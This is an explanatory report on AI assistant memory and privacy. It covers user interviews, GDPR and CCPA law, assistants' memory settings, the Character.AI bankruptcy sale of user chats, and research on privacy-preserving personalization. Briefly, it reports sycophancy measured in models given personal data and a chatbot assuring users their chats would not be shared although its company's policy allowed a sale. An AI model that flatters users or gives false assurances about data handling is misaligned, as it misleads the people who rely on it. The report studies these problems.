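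But assistants also stored or used information in ways people hadn't intended. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare drinks in the morning. After that, every time the assistant reminded the participant to drink water, it also advised having a caregiver loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another participant does research for clients, and an assistant recorded the clients' details as the participant's own. Assistants also carried information between areas of life that someone had deliberately kept apart. For example, a diet plan interfered with choosing a restaurant with a friend.

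Two participants found it acceptable for the assistant to bring up a remembered fact if it was relevant to the current task. One of them also wanted the assistant to say where the fact came from and why it was bringing it up. Some facts were unwelcome regardless of relevance. For example, one participant didn't want the assistant to remember intimate health details at all.

This helps explain why four of the eight participants who discussed a "remember this?" button on each message declined it. One objected that nobody can say in advance when a fact will be relevant, which is a serious problem for any control that makes users decide at the moment of storage. All five participants who discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores liked the idea. Another participant was happy for the assistant to remember everything and wanted control only over who could open the account.

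Twelve interviews can show how people reason but not how common each view is. The participants were unusually experienced with technology, and they could describe only the intrusions they had noticed. Taheri suggested several of the controls herself, so participants' reactions to those controls are not independent requests. Two of the three people most worried about the company were among the lightest users, who may have had less experience of memory being useful.

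### What the law requires

The participants' test of relevance resembles two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR. Purpose limitation means a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimization means the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes require.

Both depend on how broadly the company defines the purpose. If the purpose is planning meals, information about the user's diabetes is necessary and their age probably isn't. If the purpose is "personalizing your experience", almost any fact could count as necessary. A strict reading of minimization would keep the diabetes out of the prompt about the balance sheet. It is unclear whether the principle applies to each prompt or only to the memory feature as a whole.

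Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing ordinary personal data under the GDPR, so a company can sometimes store a fact about a user without asking. But unless an exception applies, Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. For a consumer assistant, the most obvious exception is explicit consent.

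#### Data that reveals something indirectly

In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice decided in case C-184/20 that the special categories include data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. These could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that the name fell within the special categories because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

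In October 2024, the Court went further in case C-21/23, which concerned a pharmacy selling through Amazon. It held that customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even though a customer might be buying for somebody else. By that reasoning, an insulin receipt in a connected mailbox is health data whether the insulin is for the user or the user's husband.

It is hard to limit how much of an assistant's memory these rulings cover. Zaman and Garimella found that a fairly old model could often guess users' religion from ordinary chats. If every chat that supports such a guess counts as special-category data, a provider would need explicit consent, or another exception, for nearly everything it stores. The rule is workable if only the guess itself counts, but a provider could then keep all of the evidence as ordinary data. A filter that keeps the word "diabetes" out of memory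 comes much closer to satisfying this narrower reading than the broader one.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, one of which would loosen the rules on special-category data that ends up in AI systems incidentally. The changes can take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt them.

#### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) mostly lets companies collect data until the consumer objects. Californians can ask a business what data it holds about them, have that data corrected or deleted, and opt out of its sale. They can also tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, such as health data.

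The law's definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers who ask for their data are entitled to those inferences too. But the right to limit sensitive information doesn't apply if the business doesn't use that information to infer characteristics about the consumer. A company could argue that it stores "type 1 diabetes" only to plan better dinners, and that the user therefore can't invoke this right.

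Regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 also require businesses covered by the law to carry out a risk assessment if they process sensitive information, with some exceptions. This puts some of the work on the company, whereas consumers must make a request to use any of the older rights.

### What the settings let users do

The three largest assistants offer broadly similar controls under different names.

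| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what it has stored | Saved memories | Notes sorted by topic | A memory summary, and facts the user has added |
| Change it | Custom instructions, or asking in a chat | Editing the notes; choosing whether to allow sensitive subjects | Adding or removing facts |
| Take it elsewhere | Account export | Account export | Account export; import from other assistants |
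| Chat without it once | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat, or personalization off for that chat |
| Switch it off | Memory setting | Separate settings for memory and for searching past chats | Separate settings for past chats, connected apps and saved activity |

Google added the memory summary to Gemini in November 2026. The summary is much easier to check than months of chats, but it covers only some of what they contain. Even if it doesn't mention diabetes, a stored chat might, and a later search of past chats could bring the subject up again.

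Deletion has a similar weakness. ChatGPT's saved memories can remain after the user deletes the chats they came from, so removing a fact completely can require deleting both the memory and the chat. Deleting both does not retract an email that the assistant has already helped write, or remove the fact from a model that has trained on it.

In March 2026, Google launched a tool that moves memories from other assistants into Gemini. The user pastes in text written by the old assistant, which Google's demonstration calls "a durable synthesis" of one person's stored memories. Gaertner notes that a system assembled this synthesis from asides over months of chats. The new company may therefore receive the old assistant's guesses mixed with the user's own statements, with nothing to distinguish them, though the user can read the text before pasting it. By contrast, under European regulators' guidance,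 the GDPR's right to data portability covers data that people provided, including records of their activity, but not what a company inferred from it.

None of these settings gives users very good control over what the assistant uses in a particular answer. Switching memory off for the hotel email would also remove any room preferences the user wanted to mention. Users have even less control over inference, because they can usually correct a guess only after the system has recorded it. No setting in the table covers what happens if the company changes owners.

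### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, including some presented as therapists and physicians. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and began looking for buyers for all or most of its assets, including its users' chats.

Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy prohibited it from transferring personal information can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy, or with the court's approval after a consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed. Customers' protection therefore depends on how the policy is worded. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. In its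 filing, the office also quoted the chatbot's answer to users who asked whether their conversations would be shared: "Not without your explicit permission."

When a chatbot tells a user that the company won't sell their data, that assurance is generated text, and the model doesn't control what the company does. But a user who asked about this and believed the answer has not knowingly agreed to a sale.

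#### What the buyer would get

In mid-November, Character.AI signed a provisional $10 million contract with a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Rijo (2026) examined the contract in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract required a court order approving the transfer of chats and account data without further consent. Character.AI's promises in it about privacy and user consent were set to expire when the sale closed, and the buyer committed to no privacy rules after that.

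An independent monitor was already due to review the proposed sale of Character.AI user data, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, a release from Oregon's justice department (Nguyen, 2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia then objected to the terms (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The sale involves more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

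Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, cites the states' objection in reporting that the chats covered self-harm, eating disorders and sexual role-play. The chats would come with each user's profile and IP address, and with the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. A risk score is an inferred attribute that the user never typed and may not know exists, and it would go to a company the user had never dealt with.

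The states also cited the privacy policy's statement that "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Users could easily read that as ruling out the sale of their data in a bankruptcy auction. But the CCPA doesn't count a transfer as a sale when a buyer takes over all or part of a business in a bankruptcy, as long as the buyer uses the data consistently with the law. The buyer has to notify consumers before it materially changes how it uses the data. Limits on the buyer are therefore especially important, and the states said the deal contained none.

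According to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), the buyer of the chats would not have to honor requests to delete data. That may not be true for Californians, since the CCPA's right to deletion would normally bind a company that buys data on 100,000 or more of them. Many other states have no comparable law.

#### The outcome so far

On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. It rejected the description of the deal as a sale of user data to a data buyer. It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that the accounts and data of under-18s would not.

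The company's argument about continuity is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations, and a buyer that keeps the service running is less alarming than a data broker. But the company could preserve continuity and still ask each adult before moving their chats, or bind the buyer to the old privacy policy. Character.AI can exclude minors only if it knows who they are, so a teenager who registered as an adult might still have their chats transferred. The announcement doesn't explain what will happen to the data that isn't transferred.

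The company says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, which is weaker than a duty users could enforce. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects the sale to close around the end of the month.

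## Can an assistant personalize with less personal data?

An assistant can often tailor an answer with much less than a full profile, but each method solves only some of the problems. Some designs keep irrelevant facts out of the answer but still send everything to the company that runs the large model (the provider). Others hide facts from the provider but not from the recipient of an email, such as a hotel.

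| Design | What the provider still receives |
|---|---|
| The model checks whether it needs the profile | The whole profile |
| Software groups memories by area of life | All the memories |
| A model on the user's device rewrites the request | The rewritten request |
| A model on the user's device edits a generic answer | The request and the edited answer |
| The developer trains the model to withhold facts | The whole profile |
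| Software checks who is in the conversation | Facts that everyone present may see |
| The assistant asks for a missing fact | That fact, if the user supplies it |

### Does this request need the profile?

Wang and colleagues, who built PRISK, tested the simplest of these designs on five models. The model first reasons about whether it needs the profile and retrieved memories for the request, then answers. The table shows scores before and after adding this step. The last column gives each model's recall of useful suggestions when it has no personal information.

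| Model | Free of irrelevant details | Useful-item recall | Recall with no personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5 → 100 | 39.1 → 45.4 | 86.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 → 91.0 | 30.6 → 38.9 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 51.7 → 96.5 | 36.6 → 42.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1 → 85.5 | 46.9 → 53.1 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 36.3 | 71.3 |

The check removed most of Claude Haiku 4.5's irrelevant remarks but recovered only 8.3 of the 52.4 points of recall the model had lost. Across the five models, it recovered 12% to 29% of the lost recall.

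Wang and colleagues argue that the gap exists because a model can easily suppress explicit mentions of the user, but the profile also changes which answers it considers. The two scores also come from different kinds of questions. The model doesn't need the profile to explain a price-to-earnings ratio, so a yes-or-no check on whether to use it gives the right result. The profile is relevant to advice on earning extra income, so the model can correctly decide to use it and still leave out as many good suggestions as before.

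Sycophancy scores improved more than recall scores did. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from about 1 to 42.5, close to the 52.1 it gets with no personal information. The other four models regained about a fifth to two-fifths of the points they had lost with personal information.

A better way to give advice might be to write a general list of suggestions without the profile, then use the profile only to reorder the list and add notes. PRISK did not test this method.

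In PRISK's version, the full profile stays in the prompt, so the user gains no privacy. Software on the user's device could instead choose the relevant fields first and send only those. For the invented user, it would send the diabetes and budget fields with the dinner request, and no profile data with the balance sheet request. The worst mistake would be to omit the diabetes from the dinner request, which can't happen when the full profile is always sent.

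### Sorting memories under headings

Hannoon and colleagues kept all memories in the prompt but grouped them by area of life. A model sorted each memory into one of eleven areas, such as health, finance, housing and schedule. In a second version, the model could add up to two areas of its own, and in a third it divided each area into subtopics.

The table shows average results for seven models on PersistBench, which tests whether models let memories leak into unrelated answers and whether they use helpful memories. The grouped rows show results for the second version, which worked best.

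| How memories reach the prompt | Leakage | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| Single list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Grouped by area | about 47% | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| Single list, with an instruction to ignore memories unless clearly necessary | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Grouped by area, with the same instruction | 25.4% | 30.7% |

Grouping helps a little, and sorting the memories of 500 users cost only $0.35 to $6.11, depending on the model. But a plain instruction reduced leakage much more than grouping did. The instruction also did better than the similarity search, with only slightly more leakage and less than half as many failures to use helpful memories.

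But the instruction's effect varied between models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cut leakage from 64% to 4% but raised failures to use helpful memories from zero to 47%. Grouping barely changed the sycophancy failure rate, which stayed near 95%.

Headings work best when each memory and each request clearly belongs to one area. But the invented user's dinner request needs one fact from health and another from finance. The tight budget would be filed under "Finance", which could make it seem more relevant than it is to a question about a company's balance sheet.

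### Rewriting the request on the user's device

A small model that runs on the user's own phone or computer can remove private details before the provider receives anything. Ramírez, Birch and Titov (2025), in *Controlling What You Share*, built a system of this kind that works as follows:

1. The user writes privacy preferences in ordinary language, for example to keep their job private but allow mention of their children.
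2. The small model rewrites the request to remove whatever the preferences protect.
3. It checks the new version. If a protected detail remains, the request stays on the device and the small model answers it alone.
4. Otherwise, the provider's large model answers the rewritten request.
5. The small model uses that answer to respond to the original request, with the private details restored.

In one example, a father of three wants a more professional version of a personal introduction. The small model replaces his job selling handbags with work in a creative field and removes the name of his neighborhood, and the final text restores both details. But the rewritten request still mentions that he enjoys spending time outdoors, which he had explicitly asked the system not to share.

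The researchers tested the system on real requests to chatbots, with privacy preferences written by a model. A judge model compared each final answer with GPT-4o's answer to the original request, and the final answer succeeded if it was at least as good.

| Model on the device | Success alone | Success with GPT-4o's help | Protected details sent | Permitted details sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 44.3% | 52.9% | 8% | 25% |
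| The same model, trained for this task | 44.3% | 68.0% | 6% | 33% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 60.0% | 66.6% | 12% | 56% |
| Presidio, a tool that removes personal identifiers | – | 51.0% | 39% | 44% |

Even with the best system, about a third of the answers were worse than if the user had sent the request unchanged. The true share could be higher, because a model judge also helped select the training examples, and the trained model may have learned to produce what such a judge scores highly.

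The trained model never leaked an email address or a card number, but it leaked 12% of protected facts about religion and 7% of those about health. These facts are harder to remove because the rest of a request often implies them. Most of the models also leaked a detail more often when sharing it seemed appropriate in context, even though the user had forbidden it.

Ramírez and colleagues designed the system to hide facts from the provider, but not from whoever reads the result. The small model could withhold the diabetes from the provider and then add it back to the hotel email in the last step.

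### Editing a generic answer on the device

Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, keep the profile on the device and send the question unchanged. The large and small models then write the answer together:

1. The small model's software finds the ten most relevant items in the user's profile.
2. The large model, which has only the question, drafts the next ten tokens.
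3. The small model reads the draft with the profile items in its prompt. For each token t, it compares the probability p(t) with that of the token it considers most likely, t\*. It accepts t if p(t)/p(t\*) is at least 0.05.
4. At the first token that fails, it substitutes t\* and discards the rest of the draft.
5. The large model continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

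A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 on whether they covered what the person asking had wanted to know.

| Who writes the answer | Qwen 2.5 models | Gemma 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, with the profile | 0.395 | 0.535 |
| Large model, without the profile | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| Both together, with the profile on the device | 0.462 | 0.587 |
| Large model, with the profile | 0.492 | 0.640 |

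Salemi and Zamani report that the combination reaches 90.3% to 95.7% of the quality that the large model reaches with the profile. This range overstates the benefit of the combination, because the large model reaches about 85% without a profile. The combination keeps 56% of the improvement from the profile with the Qwen models and 43% with the Gemma models.

#### What the edits give away

The large model has to read the corrected text to continue it, so the edits can reveal something about the user. A filter replaces details such as phone numbers and email addresses with a placeholder, but the version in the experiment would not have replaced the word "diabetes".

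To measure the leakage, Salemi and Zamani had another model act as a curious provider that reads the question and the finished answer. The model picked the right user out of five similar ones 24% of the time, compared with 22.5% from the question alone and 20% by chance. When it guessed an attribute, such as occupation or religion, from five options, it was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 55% from the question alone.

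With 200 examples in each test, these increases come to three and seven cases, too few to measure the extra leakage precisely. The curious model also didn't have the rejected drafts, which a real provider would have and which show exactly where the profile changed the answer. Still, the question clearly reveals much more than the edits do, and this design does nothing to protect the question.

The small model wrote only 9.2% of the tokens, but an answer took 23.6 seconds on average. The method also needs a large model that can stop after ten tokens and resume from edited text, which the services for GPT and Gemini did not allow.

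For the invented user's dinner, a small model would decide which parts of the recipe to change because of the diabetes. This gives the weaker model a risky task, since a wrong carbohydrate figure is the most dangerous mistake the answer could contain.

### Training a model to withhold facts

Keeping personal data from other people who read the assistant's messages requires a different kind of protection. *It Takes Two* uses a method called SELFCI to train a model to decide which facts belong in a message. The method starts with invented tasks that list facts the assistant may share and facts it should withhold. The model writes an explanation of why each fact should be shared or withheld.

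The same model then plays two teachers. One has the explanations for sharing in its prompt, and the other has the explanations for withholding. The student, which has neither, learns to match a combination of the two. For each possible next token, the target is:

target ∝ p(share)^λ × p(withhold)^(1 − λ)

Here p(share) and p(withhold) are the probabilities that the two teachers assign to the token, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, a token scores highly only if neither teacher gives it a low probability. Training with only the withholding teacher made the model leave out useful facts, and using only the sharing teacher made it reveal too much. A λ of 0.5 worked best.

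This training cut a small Qwen model's violation rate on CIMemories from about 26% to below 5%, measured after 48 tasks. A version trained by reinforcement learning on a single score had a rate of about 21%.

The trained model seems to avoid violations without simply saying very little. On a separate test, its score for including necessary facts hardly changed (65.8% to 64.1%), while its score for withholding unnecessary ones rose from 58.1% to 85.2%. It still got both right in only 55.3% of answers, up from 36.2%. In PrivacyLens, a test of agents that use tools, it leaked sensitive information in 47.1% of cases, down from 56.6%.

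The trained model might still leave hints in the hotel email, and CIMemories doesn't count hints. The provider also receives the whole profile, and users of a commercial assistant can't do this training themselves.

### Checking the audience first

A trained model can still make mistakes with any fact in its prompt. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a fixed rule that keeps some facts out of the prompt altogether. The software labels each memory with the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. If V is the set of people in the current conversation and A is the set on the label, the memory can enter the prompt only if:

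V ⊆ A

The software can use a fact from an earlier conversation only if everyone now present was also present then. A fact from a group chat with Alice and Bob can come up when the user and Bob talk alone, but a fact from a private chat with Bob can't come up in the group. If the software can't identify who is present, it uses only public facts.

No forbidden fact entered the prompt in any of 79 invented scenarios. Liu acknowledges that this follows from the rule, so the result mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly. The advantage of keeping a fact out of the prompt is that nobody can persuade the model to reveal it.

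The rule also blocks harmless facts. If Alice and Bob had each heard about the diabetes separately, the assistant still couldn't use it in a chat with both of them.

For the hotel email, the result depends on who sends it. If the assistant emails the hotel directly, the hotel counts as present, so the rule blocks the fact that the user has diabetes, along with any room preferences the user mentioned in private. If the user asks for a draft in a private chat and then sends it, only the user is present, so the rule allows everything. It also allows everything for the balance sheet, because it depends on who is present, not on whether a fact is relevant.

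### Asking for the one missing fact

An assistant with no profile can ask the user for the information it needs. In the study by Park and colleagues, students were more satisfied with answers adjusted to their expertise, which is good evidence that one well-chosen fact about the user can help.

Models don't reliably ask good questions by themselves, however. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. The models could ask up to five questions but asked 1.42 on average. In 29.0% of cases, the personalized answer suited the user less well than a generic one. Accuracy also fell by 3.5% in mathematics, although it rose by 3.1% in social reasoning.

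#### Which question to ask

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, choose questions with a small statistical model. It learns from other people's complete preferences which ones tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. If z summarizes what a user is like and H measures uncertainty about it, the value of question c is:

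gain(c) = H(z) − average over possible answers of H(z | answer to c)

The system asks the question with the largest gain, updates its estimate and repeats. After at most five questions, its answers scored 80.8% on matching the simulated users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions.

Bose and colleagues also use the answers to predict preferences that the system never asked about. A system can therefore ask for less information without holding less. In this case, the user supplies five facts, but the system ends up with a longer profile made up partly of guesses.

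This rule also works better for questions about style than for questions about rare medical facts. Suppose that one person in 100 uses insulin. A question about insulin can then remove at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty, while a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly can remove up to 1 bit. The rule would probably rank the insulin question near the bottom, even though its answer matters most for a dinner plan. For such requests, the choice of question should also depend on how much harm a wrong assumption could do.

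#### What people do after answering

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how an assistant's questions affected 180 people. Each person used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. The assistant asked half of the people two questions about their preferences before answering. Two of the three answers broke a requirement stated in the task.

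| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions about their preferences felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they accepted more faulty answers from the assistant. They also accepted more correct ones, by a similar amount, so they seem to have become less demanding in general rather than worse at telling good answers from bad. Some of this was reasonable, because the answers they received matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group received answers based on preferences chosen at random.

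People also accepted a larger share of answers when the mistake was in a part they had been asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). In one scenario with a mistake elsewhere, the assistant asks whether the user will install a lock themselves, then recommends a suitable one that takes two weeks to arrive, although the user needs it within one week.

If an assistant helping to plan dinner asks about health needs and the user mentions diabetes, the user may then be less likely to check the assistant's carbohydrate figures. The assistant could reduce this risk by showing how it calculated them.

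Zheng and colleagues had no group with a stored profile, so their experiment can't show whether people prefer answering questions to having the assistant remember their details. Someone with diabetes who plans dinner every day would soon tire of the same question, and storing the condition for use only in meal requests would be a sensible compromise. The assistant can also save answers typed into a chat to its memory, so a user who wants to share a fact only once may need a temporary chat.

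The assistant needs none of the three stored facts to help with the balance sheet. Asking one question about how much accounting the user knows would help more than the whole profile. For the hotel email, the assistant can ask what the user needs in the room rather than about their health. If the user says they need a refrigerator, the assistant can write a useful email without a diagnosis reaching the provider or the hotel.
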